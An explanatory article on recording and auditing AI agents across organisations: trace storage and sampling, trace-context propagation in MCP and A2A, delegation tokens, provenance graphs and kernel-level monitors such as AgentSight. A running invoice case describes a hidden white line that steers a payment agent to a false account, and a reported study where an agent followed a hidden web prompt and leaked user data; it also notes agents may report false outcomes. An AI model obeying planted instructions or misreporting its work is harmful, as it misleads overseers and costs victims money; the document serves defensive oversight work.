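Text takes much more space, mainly because each model call repeats earlier messages. A language model does not retain earlier calls, so the software around it normally sends the conversation so far with each new one, and `gen_ai.input.messages` holds all of it. In Greptime's example of a complete trace, the first model call has 1,523 input tokens and the second has 2,841. The second call reads 1,523 tokens from the provider's cache, so more than half of its input had already been sent.

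The repetition grows quickly with the length of the task. If the first call has *a* input tokens and every later call adds *b*, then *n* calls record a total of

*n* × *a* + *b* × *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

input tokens. Take *a* = 1,500 and *b* = 1,300, close to Greptime's example, and a longer task with 40 model calls and 39 tool calls. The total is about 1.07 million tokens, or 4.3 megabytes at four characters per token. The distinct text is only about 52,000 tokens, or 0.2 megabytes. For an organisation that runs 10,000 such tasks a day, the estimate looks like this:

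| What the organisation keeps | Per task | Per day | Over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans without text | 0.08 MB | 0.8 GB | 0.15 TB |
| Text, each message stored once | 0.2 MB | 2 GB | 0.4 TB |
| Text, full history on every model call | 4.3 MB | 43 GB | 7.8 TB |

These are rough figures for plain text. Scanned documents and images would raise them, and agents that summarise or drop old messages would lower the last row. But the comparison between rows holds for any long task. It suggests that an organisation can keep all the distinct text in about a twentieth of the space by storing each message once and having the spans refer to it.

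Long histories may also be cut short. OpenTelemetry warns that the text may exceed the size limits of monitoring systems, and it allows instrumentation to truncate messages. If the software keeps only the first 2,000 characters of each message and the white line is at the bottom of a long invoice, the record will be missing the most important line.

Providers count tokens differently, which matters if a team uses the counts to spot unusual activity or estimate costs. Holloran explains that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's covers only uncached ones. A call with 2,841 input tokens, 1,523 of them cached, would appear as 2,841 under OpenAI's method and 1,318 under Anthropic's. The conventions call for the full count, so the instrumentation has to add the cached tokens to Anthropic's figure before it reaches a dashboard.

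### Does recording slow the agent down?

Recording usually doesn't slow an agent down much. Creating a span means writing a small record in memory, and tracing libraries normally send finished spans in batches in the background. The model call in Greptime's example takes 1.23 seconds, so the user is unlikely to notice the added delay.

Saving the text can slow an agent down if it waits for each upload to finish. OpenTelemetry leaves that choice to each application. If the upload for each model call took 50 milliseconds, waiting would add 2 seconds to a task with 40 calls. If the agent doesn't wait, it avoids the delay, but a crash can destroy whatever hasn't been sent, and investigators often most want the last few steps before a crash. A sensible compromise is to wait only before actions that are hard to undo. For example, the coordinating agent could confirm that its record is saved before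 it instructs the payment agent, and upload everything else in the background.

Software often repeats a failed model call automatically. Holloran advises that one span should cover the whole operation, including retries, because otherwise the recorded delay is too short. But a single span could hide a duplicate payment. If the first attempt went through but the confirmation got lost, the retry may pay the supplier twice. Each payment attempt should therefore have its own span beneath the main one.

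### Sampling

Operators of ordinary software usually cut costs by sampling, which means keeping only some traces. If a website handles a million similar requests, 1% of them will show where it is slow. But security investigations often concern one particular task, and an organisation that keeps a random 10% of traces will have no trace for nine out of ten disputed payments. If the three companies in the invoice case each independently kept a random 10%, all three parts of the trace would survive for only one payment in a thousand.

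Amazon Web Services advises keeping every trace of security-critical operations and a sample of the routine ones. This is good advice, but it's harder to follow with agents than with ordinary software because agents decide what to do as they go along. Many systems decide whether to keep a trace at the moment the trace starts. At that point the coordinating agent has only a one-sentence request from an employee, and nobody knows yet whether the task will involve a payment.

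The attributes available at the start don't help much either. OpenTelemetry lists the ones that instrumentation should supply early so that a sampler can use them. For agents, these are the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. The list doesn't include the agent's ID, so a rule such as "keep everything from payment agents" takes extra work to implement.

The alternative is to decide whether to keep a trace after the task ends, when the system can check the trace for a payment. The system then has to hold every span until the task finishes, which may take hours. It also has only the spans that reach it, so the payment company could not make this decision for the supplier.

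A simpler policy is to keep every span and save money by storing each message once and deleting text sooner for low-risk tasks. Spans without text take up an estimated 2% of the space that full histories do, so dropping them saves almost nothing. Even after deleting the text, an organisation can still see when each payment happened and which agent it went through.

### The log as a target

Text is also the riskiest part of the record to store. An employee may mention a colleague's illness to explain why a payment is urgent, or paste a password into a prompt because an agent needs it. Tool results can contain customer records, contracts and access keys. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data, and that tool arguments and results may too.

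The systems that agents read from each have their own protections. Only a few people can open the payroll system, for example, but if an agent reads a salary table and the trace keeps the result, everyone who can read traces can read the salaries. Holloran observes that a company's tracing supplier probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. An attacker who breaks into the trace store gets material from every system that the agents can reach, and possibly the passwords to those systems.

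Employees also have reason to worry that a manager could use security records to judge their performance, since the records show how each person phrases requests, how often they ask for help and what they get wrong. A company that wants its staff to use the official agents, instead of private accounts that leave no trace, should tell them what it records and rule out using the records this way.

These are good reasons to leave text out by default, but doing so also removes the evidence in the invoice case. An organisation that wants both privacy and evidence can redact the text, store it separately, limit who may read it or delete it early. Each option limits an investigator in a different way.

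**Redaction** removes sensitive details before storage. OpenTelemetry lets an organisation use its own code, called a hook, to alter messages before the instrumentation records them. This works well for passwords, which an investigator rarely needs, but bank details are harder. If a filter replaced every account number with "[ACCOUNT]", the two numbers in the invoice would look identical and the record would no longer show the attack. A better filter uses a secret key to replace each number with its own consistent code. The investigator can then see that the invoice contained two different accounts, and can compare both codes with the code for the supplier's real account. Names and health details in free text are hard to find automatically, so redaction will always miss some.

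**Storage by reference** puts the text in a separate, better protected store and leaves only a pointer on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, and Greptime, which sells such storage, believes that most teams end up with it. Engineers can then investigate a slow agent without seeing anyone's prompts. Investigators can still read the full text through the pointer, unless the file has been deleted or moved. In the text from before the move, OpenTelemetry had not yet standardized the format of these pointers, so another company's tools may not be able to read them.

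Sampling can also break the link between a span and its stored text. OpenTelemetry recommends running the upload hook whether or not the system keeps the span. This can save the text of a task that the sampler discards, but nobody will find that text unless the hook saves the trace's identifier with it. The pointer should also lead to the organisation's own copy of the invoice, because the supplier could replace the version in its document store after the payment.

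**Access limits** keep the full evidence, and their main drawback is delay. A company might require two people to approve each reading of stored prompts and keep a record of who read what. The delay is acceptable when investigating a complaint about last month's invoice, but less so during an attack, when waiting two hours for approval could allow more false payments. The company therefore needs an emergency procedure, with a review afterwards. Automatic detectors also need access to the text, and a detector account that can read everything is a valuable target for attackers.

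**Short retention** limits how much a thief can take, but the company may delete evidence before anybody notices a problem. If it deletes text after 30 days and suppliers normally allow 30 days for payment, the supplier in the invoice case would have no reason to complain until the text was gone. The spans would still show that a payment took place, but not why it went to the wrong account. The company should keep the text for each payment until a complaint is no longer likely, and if a complaint arrives, it should stop deleting anything connected with it. The AI Act's six-month minimum would cover most such complaints, but it doesn't apply to these agents.

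Wang recommends writing the policy before turning on content capture. It should specify which environments may record full text, what the software filters out, where the data may be stored and for how long, and who can retrieve it. The answers can differ between agents. A scheduling assistant may not need text stored for more than a week, while the coordinating agent should probably keep every invoice it reads, with account numbers coded, for as long as the accounts department keeps its own copies.

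## How is one task followed from agent to agent and system to system?

The first system that handles the task creates the identifier that joins spans into a trace. That system sends the identifier with every request, and each system that receives it passes it on. The trace context is the set of identifiers that travel with a request.

This works well as long as every system on the route passes the context on. If one system drops it, the trace splits in two, usually without any error message. A trace records only which operation started which, so an investigator needs other records to find out who authorised a payment or which line of a document led to it.

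### Inside a traceparent value

The usual format comes from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. It puts the identifiers in an HTTP header, a line of information that accompanies a web request. In the invoice case, the coordinating agent's request to the supplier's agent might carry this header:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e4a90b2d84f6fa3150e9d6b7c2f18-4b1d0e62c9a7f385-01
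```

| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace id | `7c1e4a90b2d84f6fa3150e9d6b7c2f18` | 32 hexadecimal digits that stay the same for the whole task |
| Parent id | `4b1d0e62c9a7f385` | 16 hexadecimal digits that identify the span that sent this request |
| Flags | `01` | The sender may have recorded its span (`00` means it did not) |

The supplier's agent keeps the trace id and creates a span with a new 16-digit id, storing `4b1d0e62c9a7f385` as that span's parent. When it calls the MCP server, it sends the same trace id and puts the id of its current span in the parent position. The MCP server does the same with anything it calls. Each system stores only its own spans and the id of the span that called it. Tracing software assembles the tree later, so no system needs a record of the whole route.

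If a request arrives without a traceparent, or with one the receiver can't read, the receiver creates a new trace id and continues.

W3C recommends random trace ids. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible ids, so companies can create their own without consulting each other. Among a trillion random ids, the chance that any two match is about one in 700 trillion.

The flag helps separate systems keep the same traces. If the coordinating agent keeps a random 10% of traces and the supplier and the payment company follow its flag, all three parts are kept for one payment in ten. If each sampled 10% independently, all three parts would be kept for only one payment in a thousand. But the flag is only a recommendation, and a receiver may ignore it because it doesn't trust the caller or can't record so much.

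Two optional fields can accompany the traceparent. `tracestate` holds data for particular tracing products, and `baggage` holds named values that an application defines, such as a customer number.

### Why MCP needed its own rule

MCP also runs over connections that have no headers. In one such arrangement, called stdio, an agent starts an MCP server as a program on the same computer and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output.

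One connection can also carry calls from several tasks. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, allows clients to mix unrelated requests on one connection and forbids servers from treating a connection as a conversation. If a task's identifier were attached to the connection, some calls would end up in the wrong task's trace.

The same can happen over HTTP because several tool calls can share one long-lived web request, as punitmahes points out in *Support for OpenTelemetry Context Propagation for MCP via _meta field*. The July 2026 version makes each tool call a self-contained request, so this should mainly affect older software.

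A Specification Enhancement Proposal called SEP-414 solves both problems by putting the identifiers inside the message. It reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in a field called `_meta`. The supplier's agent could request the invoice with a message like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_document",
    "arguments": { "invoice": "INV-2041" },
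    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e4a90b2d84f6fa3150e9d6b7c2f18-9e37a5c01b6d2f48-01"
    }
  }
}
```

Custom names in `_meta` normally start with a prefix that identifies their owner. SEP-414 makes an exception for three names because existing software already used them without a prefix. According to the Model Context Protocol's page on the proposal, a trace would break if one program wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` and another looked for `traceparent`. Cole (2025) made the same argument for the Agent Client Protocol, a related standard, which now reserves the same three names.

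SEP-414 has Final status, and Model Context Protocol (2026) lists it among the minor changes in the July 2026 specification. Any trace context in these fields must follow the W3C formats, but a client can comply without sending any.

Two other changes in that release make trace context more important. According to the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the release removes the session id that every call from a client used to carry. It also begins to phase out MCP's own logging feature, with OpenTelemetry as the suggested replacement for structured records. An investigator who used to group calls by session now needs the trace id or an identifier that the application adds.

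### How far software supports it

Developers usually build MCP clients and servers with software kits, which vary in how much of the tracing they handle. The official Python kit handles most of it. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) added code that puts the trace identifiers into outgoing requests, reads them from incoming ones and creates a span on each side. The project accepted the change on 31 March 2026. The code records nothing until a developer sets up tracing.

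Version 2 of the Python kit passes the context on automatically, according to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents. For version 1, Strands has to modify the kit's private code so that servers can read the identifiers. Cole also lists built-in support in the C# kit and a separate add-on for Go.

The Ruby kit only delivers the values, and Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* tells developers to pass them to a tracing library themselves. The TypeScript kit takes the same approach, according to the change notes in *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*. A supplier could therefore run an up-to-date MCP server that receives every trace id without storing any of them.

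If Strands Agents fails to add the identifiers to a tool call, it logs the error and lets the call go ahead. This is sensible, since a tracing fault shouldn't block a payment, but it means the trace can be missing a link even when everything else works.

Gateways, which sit between agents and tools to check or redirect traffic, also need to read the trace context from where the agent writes it. punitmahes asked the gateway maker Kong for a feature that reads the identifiers from `_meta`. In an example from *Observability in Agentic Networking*, Kube Agentic Networking's proposal for gateways on Kubernetes, an MCP call carries its traceparent in the HTTP header instead. If an agent writes the context only to `_meta` and the gateway reads only headers, the gateway starts its own trace, and its decision to allow the call is recorded separately from the call itself. Over HTTP, an agent can avoid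 this by sending the context in both places.

### Messages between agents, and queues

A2A runs over HTTP, so it can use the ordinary traceparent header. A2A's guidance for companies recommends, but doesn't require, that both sides take part in tracing and pass on the W3C headers. *Tracing Remote Agents* describes how AG2, a framework for building agents, does this. Software on the calling side adds a traceparent to each request, and software on the receiving side reads it before the agent starts work. For connections where a program can't set headers, Aion has published an A2A extension that puts the same values in the request's metadata.

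A task is harder to trace through a message queue, which stores messages until another program is ready to process them, perhaps minutes or hours later. Suppose the payment agent puts its transfer in a queue, and a second program collects 200 transfers from 200 tasks and sends them to the bank as one batch. A span can have only one parent, so the batch's span can't sit beneath all 200 payment instructions, and the program starts a new trace. It can add links to the 200 earlier spans, but only if its developers have set this up.

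AWS's *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions* recommends a second identifier for such cases, the correlation id. The tracing system creates the trace id, while the application creates the correlation id and copies it into every message, so it stays the same when the program that reads the queue starts a new trace. AWS advises putting both identifiers in every message between agents so that an investigator can start from any point in the chain.

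In the invoice case, the correlation id could be a payment reference that the coordinating agent creates at the start. The payment company would store it with each transfer in the batch, and a search for it would bring up both traces. But developers have to copy the reference at every step themselves, and one forgotten step breaks the link.

### The invoice payment as one trace

If every system passes the context on, the invoice case produces one tree across three organisations. Each four-digit code is the start of a span id.

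```
Trace 7c1e4a90b2d84f6fa3150e9d6b7c2f18

invoke_agent coordinating-agent                  Employee's company
├── chat  (decides to ask for the invoice)       Employee's company
├── invoke_agent supplier-agent         4b1d     Employee's company
│   └── invoke_agent supplier-agent     c58e     Supplier
│       └── tools/call get_document     9e37     Supplier
│           └── tools/call get_document d20c     Supplier's MCP server
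├── chat  (reads invoice, picks account)         Employee's company
├── invoke_agent payment-agent          63fa     Employee's company
│   └── invoke_agent payment-agent      a07b     Payment company
│       └── execute_tool transfer       18d4     Payment company
└── chat  (tells the employee it has paid)       Employee's company
```

Three requests carry the context from one system to another:

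| Request | Trace id | Parent id sent | Where it travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent to supplier's agent | `7c1e…2f18` | `4b1d…` | HTTP header |
| Supplier's agent to MCP server | `7c1e…2f18` | `9e37…` | `_meta` |
| Coordinating agent to payment agent | `7c1e…2f18` | `63fa…` | HTTP header |

These three operations appear twice in the tree because the caller and the receiver each record their own side. The pairs serve as a check. If the employee's company has span `4b1d` but nobody can produce a span beneath it, either the supplier recorded nothing or the context was lost on the way.

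The tree also separates forty tasks running at once, because spans with the same trace id belong to the same task, no matter how much the companies' clocks differ.

### When one system drops the context

Now suppose the supplier's agent is behind a gateway that removes headers it doesn't recognise. The agent receives no traceparent, so it creates a new trace id.

```
Trace 7c1e…2f18                              Trace e94b…70ad

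invoke_agent coordinating-agent              invoke_agent supplier-agent       c58e
├── chat                                     └── tools/call get_document       9e37
├── invoke_agent supplier-agent     4b1d         └── tools/call get_document   d20c
├── chat
├── invoke_agent payment-agent      63fa
│   └── invoke_agent payment-agent  a07b
│       └── execute_tool transfer   18d4
└── chat
```

Every span still exists and nothing reports an error, but the investigator can no longer tell which document fetch served this payment. If the supplier's agent handled thirty requests from this customer in the same minute, timestamps alone won't identify the right one. The invoice number can narrow the search if both companies log it, although several tasks may have fetched the same invoice.

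The payment branch survives because the coordinating agent sends that request directly. If the payment company's gateway had dropped the context instead, the damage would probably be worse. The supplier's complaint is about a transfer, so the investigation would start at the payment company, where the trace would begin with an instruction of unknown origin.

In *fix*, a proposed change to the agent platform kagent, syn-zhu (2026) reports that kagent's controller dropped the context in this way, by discarding HTTP headers, including the traceparent, when it passed requests to an agent. Without any context, nothing links one call to another. DZone's tutorial *Part 3* describes an agent that looks into a customer's problem in several steps, which would appear in the access logs as four unrelated web requests.

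A company can find such breaks by searching for traces that begin in the wrong place. An MCP server never starts a task by itself, so a trace whose first span comes from one is almost certainly missing its beginning. Testing each route with a harmless task also helps, because the context may be lost on only some routes.

### Who called, and who authorised it

A trace shows a chain of causes, while a delegation chain is the sequence in which authority passes from a person to an agent and then to further agents. The two can have different members. The supplier's agent is in the trace because its invoice led to the false payment, but nobody authorised it to pay anything, so it isn't in the delegation chain. Similarly, a timer may start an agent every night, but the authority comes from a manager who approved the job six months ago.

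TinyFish, an AI company, points out that OpenTelemetry has no attribute to record who authorised an agent to act, or whether a policy or a person permitted a tool call. The trace of the invoice payment would look the same even if the employee had no right to approve payments.

Access tokens can fill part of this gap. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for permissions, an authorization server issues tokens that let a program use a service on someone's behalf. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) describes how a program can trade one token for another before it calls the next system.

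The new token can use either delegation or impersonation. With delegation, it identifies both the employee and the agent acting for them, which helps an investigator who needs to know whether a person or an agent made the payment. Impersonation doesn't help with this because the token identifies only the employee, so the receiving system can't distinguish the agent from the employee.

A delegation token identifies the agent in a field called `act`, short for "actor". When a second agent takes over, the server can place the earlier agent inside the new `act` field. The payment agent might present this token to the transfer system:

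```json
{
  "sub": "employee@company.example",
  "aud": "transfers.example",
  "scope": "pay_approved_invoice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinating-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. The token therefore shows that the employee's authority passed first to the coordinating agent and then to the payment agent.

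RFC 8693 lets the authorization server decide whether to include actors at all, so a token may not show who acted. The nested actors are "informational only", so the transfer system must not use them to decide whether to allow a payment. The exchange also does not tightly link the new token to the old one. If the company cancels the employee's token, the payment agent's token may keep working until it expires.

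The standard also lacks common rules for preserving and checking the chain over several exchanges, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes six ways to record the chain. They differ in how many of the actors later systems can see and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. An earlier version (IETF, 2026) mentions systems that use MCP and A2A. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) deals with agents that act for people across company borders, as in the invoice case. These are all drafts, so companies can't yet expect their partners to support them.

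Kube Agentic Networking proposes a simpler method, putting the user and agent ids in the `baggage` field. This is easy to add and makes traces easier to search, but any system on the route can write anything there, so a signed token is better evidence. The proposal also creates a span for each permission rule that a gateway checks, so the trace would at least show which rule allowed the payment.

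A company can connect the two chains by storing the actors listed in the token, or an identifier for the token, on the payment's span. Storing the token itself would be a security risk, because a thief could use it until it expired.

None of this would have stopped the false payment, because the employee had authorised the coordinating agent to pay the invoice and the permission in the token doesn't specify a bank account.

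### Partners, leaks and forged identifiers

Passing on a trace id doesn't give anyone access to the other company's spans. If each company stores its own spans, AG2's documentation suggests searching for the same trace id in each store. The employee's company would send the id to the supplier and ask for the matching spans. The supplier is more likely to agree to this than to a request for an afternoon's logs, because it would be sharing much less. The supplier could also leave out the text and still share the times, the outcome and a digital fingerprint of the file it sent.

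A called agent can also return a record of its steps with its answer. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional extension that lists each call the agent makes to a tool or to another agent. If the other agent also supports the extension, its steps appear nested inside those of the agent that called it. The employee's company would then learn about the document fetch without asking. But the supplier has to adopt the extension, and the list contains only what the supplier's software reports.

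Trace ids can reveal business relationships. If the supplier and the payment company use the same fraud-checking service during this task, the service could see the same trace id in both requests and infer that the companies share a customer. W3C calls such concerns "theoretical rather than practical", though it allows a service to restart the trace at its border. A company that does this should keep a private record matching outside ids to inside ids, or it too will lose the connection between them.

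Baggage is riskier because every later system can read its values. Under Aion's extension, developers should not put secrets or direct personal data there. If they used an internal employee code instead, the company could still identify the person, but the code would mean little to the supplier.

Anyone who can send a request can choose its trace id. An attacker who knows the id of a real task can attach unrelated spans to it, and W3C warns that forged ids can make monitoring data unusable. An attacker can also run up the victim's tracing bill by sending many requests with the sampled flag set. The names MCP clients give themselves are also unverified, and the MCP specification advises against relying on them for security decisions.

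One defence is to start a new trace for every request from outside and store the incoming trace id as an attribute. This stops outsiders from adding branches to the company's own trace tree, while investigators can still search for the incoming id. However, investigators have to join the traces themselves, so it makes sense to continue the original trace for partners who have proved their identity. This defence does not protect stored spans from later changes.

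### Long tasks and shared memory

When a task lasts for days, an investigator who looks on the second day may find dozens of spans whose parent hasn't been sent yet, because tracing libraries normally send a span only after the operation has finished. MCP's Tasks extension also divides long jobs into separate calls. The server answers the first call with a task handle, which the client uses to check progress or cancel the job. These calls may belong to different traces, particularly if the agent has restarted in between. It is usually easier to treat a long job as several short traces that share a correlation id. The task handle can serve as that id if every system records it.

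When a server needs to remember things between calls, MCP's designers recommend that a tool create an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model then includes in later calls. An investigator can use this identifier to connect those calls, but only if the organisation has set its systems to record tool arguments.

Shared memory connects agents that never call each other. If one agent saves the false account number on Monday and another reads it on Thursday, the two tasks have separate traces, and no request passed between them to carry the context. The memory system can store the trace id and span id of the write with each item, so that the span for Thursday's read can include a link to Monday's task.

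### Influence that passes through a document

The white line in the invoice influenced the payment without calling anything, so the trace contains no link between the two.

A provenance graph records such connections explicitly. Wang and colleagues' graph has two kinds of node. Execution units are events, such as a tool call or a memory read, and evidence units are pieces of information, such as a document, a message or the amount in a payment instruction. Each connection has a type, and a node can have any number of connections, whereas a span has only one parent.

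Part of the graph for the invoice case might look like this, with simplified names for the connections:

| From | Connection | To |
|---|---|---|
| Document fetch | produced | Invoice file |
| Invoice file | contains | White line with the false account |
| Second model call | read | White line with the false account |
| Account number in the payment instruction | derived from | White line with the false account |
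| Transfer | used | Account number in the payment instruction |
| Supplier's account in the company's records | contradicts | Account number in the payment instruction |

An investigator can start at the transfer and follow the connections back to the white line, without reading every span in between. The last row is the most useful for detecting the fraud. Wang and colleagues distinguish information that influenced an action from information that supports it, because false information can cause an action without justifying it. The company's records contradict the white line, even though it clearly influenced the payment.

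Software can add some of these connections automatically. It can easily find a bank account number in the text the model read, because the digits match exactly. If a model summarises six documents in its own words, determining which document led to which sentence is much harder. Wang and colleagues therefore use "candidate" links where information could have flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has established whether the source supports it.

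Nobody seems to have tested a full graph of this kind from start to finish. Wang and colleagues catalogued several benchmarks that test parts of the chain, but none that evaluates all of it. For now, a company could reasonably start by recording the source of a few important values, such as account numbers, amounts and recipients.

A graph can also reconnect broken traces. If the supplier and the employee's company both store a digital fingerprint of the invoice file, the same document appears in both sets of records, even if a gateway dropped the trace context between them. The investigator can then follow the account number back to the supplier's document store. Finding out who added the white line requires the store's edit history, because that person may never have used an agent.

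## What if an agent's records are incomplete or false?

An organisation can find gaps and false entries in an agent's records by comparing them with records that the agent's own software did not write. The software that runs an agent, known as its framework, sends requests to the model, carries out tool calls and usually produces the spans. A fault in the framework, or an attacker who controls it, can therefore corrupt both the agent's work and the records of that work. Protecting a record against later changes doesn't help if it was wrong when the framework wrote it.

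### How records go wrong

Ordinary faults can leave gaps in an agent's records. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 365 records from five coding-agent frameworks with a log they kept outside the frameworks. They found 33 records that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent, a widely used framework that they ran unmodified. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the refused reply nor the refusal, so the finished record looks complete.

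A similar fault could hide evidence in the invoice case. If the model had first asked in one reply to pay both accounts, the investigator would see only the later request to pay the second account.

Gaps also appear when an agent starts a program outside the framework. If an agent writes and runs a script, the framework records the command, but the script may open files, start other programs and contact other computers without producing any spans. The opposite error is also possible because, as Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave*, a recorded command does not prove that the program ran.

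An agent's own account of its work may also be false. The coordinating agent could tell the employee that it has paid the supplier even if the transfer failed.

Reviewers often miss false records, even when they read carefully. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and gave the originals and the altered copies to AI models and human volunteers. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. The volunteers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The researchers had made the changes hard to spot, so reviewers would probably catch more of any clumsier changes.

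### Where an agent can be observed

| Observation point | Visible there | Not visible there |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's framework | Prompts, model replies, tool calls, sub-agents | Whatever the framework fails to record, and the activity of programs outside it |
| A gateway between the agent and its tools or model | Each request and reply that passes through, with its contents | Requests that take another route; files and programs on the agent's computer |
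| The operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The purpose of an action, unless the monitoring tool also captures model traffic; events on other computers |
| The system acted upon | The effect itself, such as a transfer or a changed record | The user's request and the text the model read |

The framework's record best shows why an agent acted, but it is weak evidence when the framework itself is in doubt. The system the agent acted on usually has the best evidence of what happened, because its owner needs a correct record for its own purposes. The payment company, for example, has to know where it sent the money, whatever the coordinating agent's log contains.

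A gateway is often the easiest independent observer to add, because it can keep its own record of every request and can also block requests. The added delay can be small. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a firewall that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a protected record of the decision. The firewall added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls.

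A gateway's record is complete only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway. Dai and colleagues enforced this in 84 of their runs by placing the agent in a network whose only exit was a logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. In the invoice case, the company could achieve something similar by keeping the payment credentials in the gateway, so that the payment company would reject any instruction sent directly by the agent.

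### AgentSight

Monitoring an agent from the operating system works even when its makers provide no way to add tracing. The best-known research tool of this kind is *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs run whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a file being opened. Before accepting a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and can't corrupt memory.

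AgentSight collects two streams of data. The first is the traffic between the agent and its model. This traffic is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight reads it on the agent's computer, before encryption or after decryption. The second is system events, such as starting a program, opening a file or making a network connection. To limit the volume of data, AgentSight follows only the agent and any programs that the agent starts, directly or through other programs.

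It then matches each model reply with the events that the reply caused, using three clues:

- **Ancestry:** the agent, or a program it started, caused the event.
- **Timing:** the event came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Content:** a file name, web address or command from the reply reappears in the event.

A second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst, reads the combined record and explains anything suspicious.

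Zheng and colleagues describe three case studies. In the first, they told a coding agent to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a file of user account details to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. In the second, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same invalid arguments, and AgentSight detected the loop. In the third, AgentSight tracked six coding agents working on one project and found that they were delaying each other by locking the same files.

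These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often it misses an attack or raises a false alarm. The second model's verdict is an interpretation of the evidence, so an investigator should keep the logged events as well as the verdict.

AgentSight slowed the agent by 3.4% when the agent studied a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project, an average of 2.9%. Each task's figure comes from only three runs with the tool and three without. A later paper by another team, *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on similar tasks, so a slowdown of a few per cent seems a fair estimate.

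In the invoice case, AgentSight could capture the text of the invoice as it was sent to the model, including both account numbers, even if the framework recorded no text. It would also record the connection to the payment company, but not the transfer itself, because that happens on another company's computer.

According to eunomia-bpf's documentation for *AgentSight*, the tool's eBPF capture needs Linux and administrator rights. On Windows and macOS, the tool instead reads session files that the agents write themselves, so the result is no longer independent of the agent. AgentSight also can't use eBPF to trace Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent. The captured data can include prompts and replies, which makes it as sensitive as a trace store with full text.

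### Newer tools from 2026

Bao and colleagues identify two weaknesses in AgentSight's matching. It follows only the agent and the programs it starts, and its time window is too short to catch delayed effects. If an agent writes a file today and an unrelated program acts on that file tomorrow, AgentSight can't connect the two actions.

AgentLoupe, a tool from Bao and colleagues, attaches a label to each exchange between an agent and a model and keeps it in the kernel. The label passes to the programs the agent starts and the files it writes, and then to any program that opens those files. In two tests, AgentLoupe traced a delayed action back to the model exchange behind it. It slowed the agent by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often labels spread too far or get lost, so an investigator should treat a label as a strong lead.

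*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows programs and files in a similar way but ignores prompts. In its test, an agent's script wrote a file that an independent program later read. A conventional application trace stopped at the agent, while Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs. It increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%. Its markers can disappear when the computer restarts, and it sometimes links a program to the one that started it even when no data passed between them.

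Wong and Chen are more concerned about wrong links than missing ones, since a wrong link can cause one agent to be blamed for another's action. Their system, ExecWeave, stores what the agent reported separately from what it observed on the machine. It connects a reported command to a program only if exactly one observed program fits, and labels even that link as an inference. The rule can still produce a wrong link if ExecWeave never observed the right program and only one wrong program fits. The version of its collector that also runs on Windows and macOS increased median running time by 62% to 409% in tests on Linux.

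Operating-system records may also be unreliable. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) reviewed thirteen tools that record or could record kernel events and found that most cannot guarantee that the events they capture are intact and available. An operating-system record is still useful because it is unlikely to contain the same error as the framework's record.

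### Protecting a record from later changes

The simplest protection is storage that the agent cannot write to directly. The agent sends its entries to a collector that runs under a different account, ideally on a different computer. The collector accepts new entries but offers no way to edit or delete old ones. An attacker who takes over the agent can send false entries from that moment on, but cannot alter the earlier ones.

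A hash chain makes changes visible even if somebody gains access to the storage. A hash is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a piece of data. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate computer, calculates each entry's hash from its contents, its sequence number and the hash of the entry before it. With invented and shortened hashes, three entries from the invoice case might look like this:

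| No. | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received invoice INV-2041 | `0000` | `a41f` |
| 2 | Instructed payment to the account ending 7731 | `a41f` | `5c9e` |
| 3 | Received confirmation of payment | `5c9e` | `e207` |

If somebody changes the account in entry 2 to the supplier's real one, ending 2290, the contents produce a different hash, such as `b83d`, which doesn't match the stored `5c9e`. If the person then changes the stored hash to `b83d`, it doesn't match the previous hash recorded in entry 3, which is still `5c9e`. To hide the change, the person has to recalculate the hash of every later entry, which also changes the last hash in the chain.

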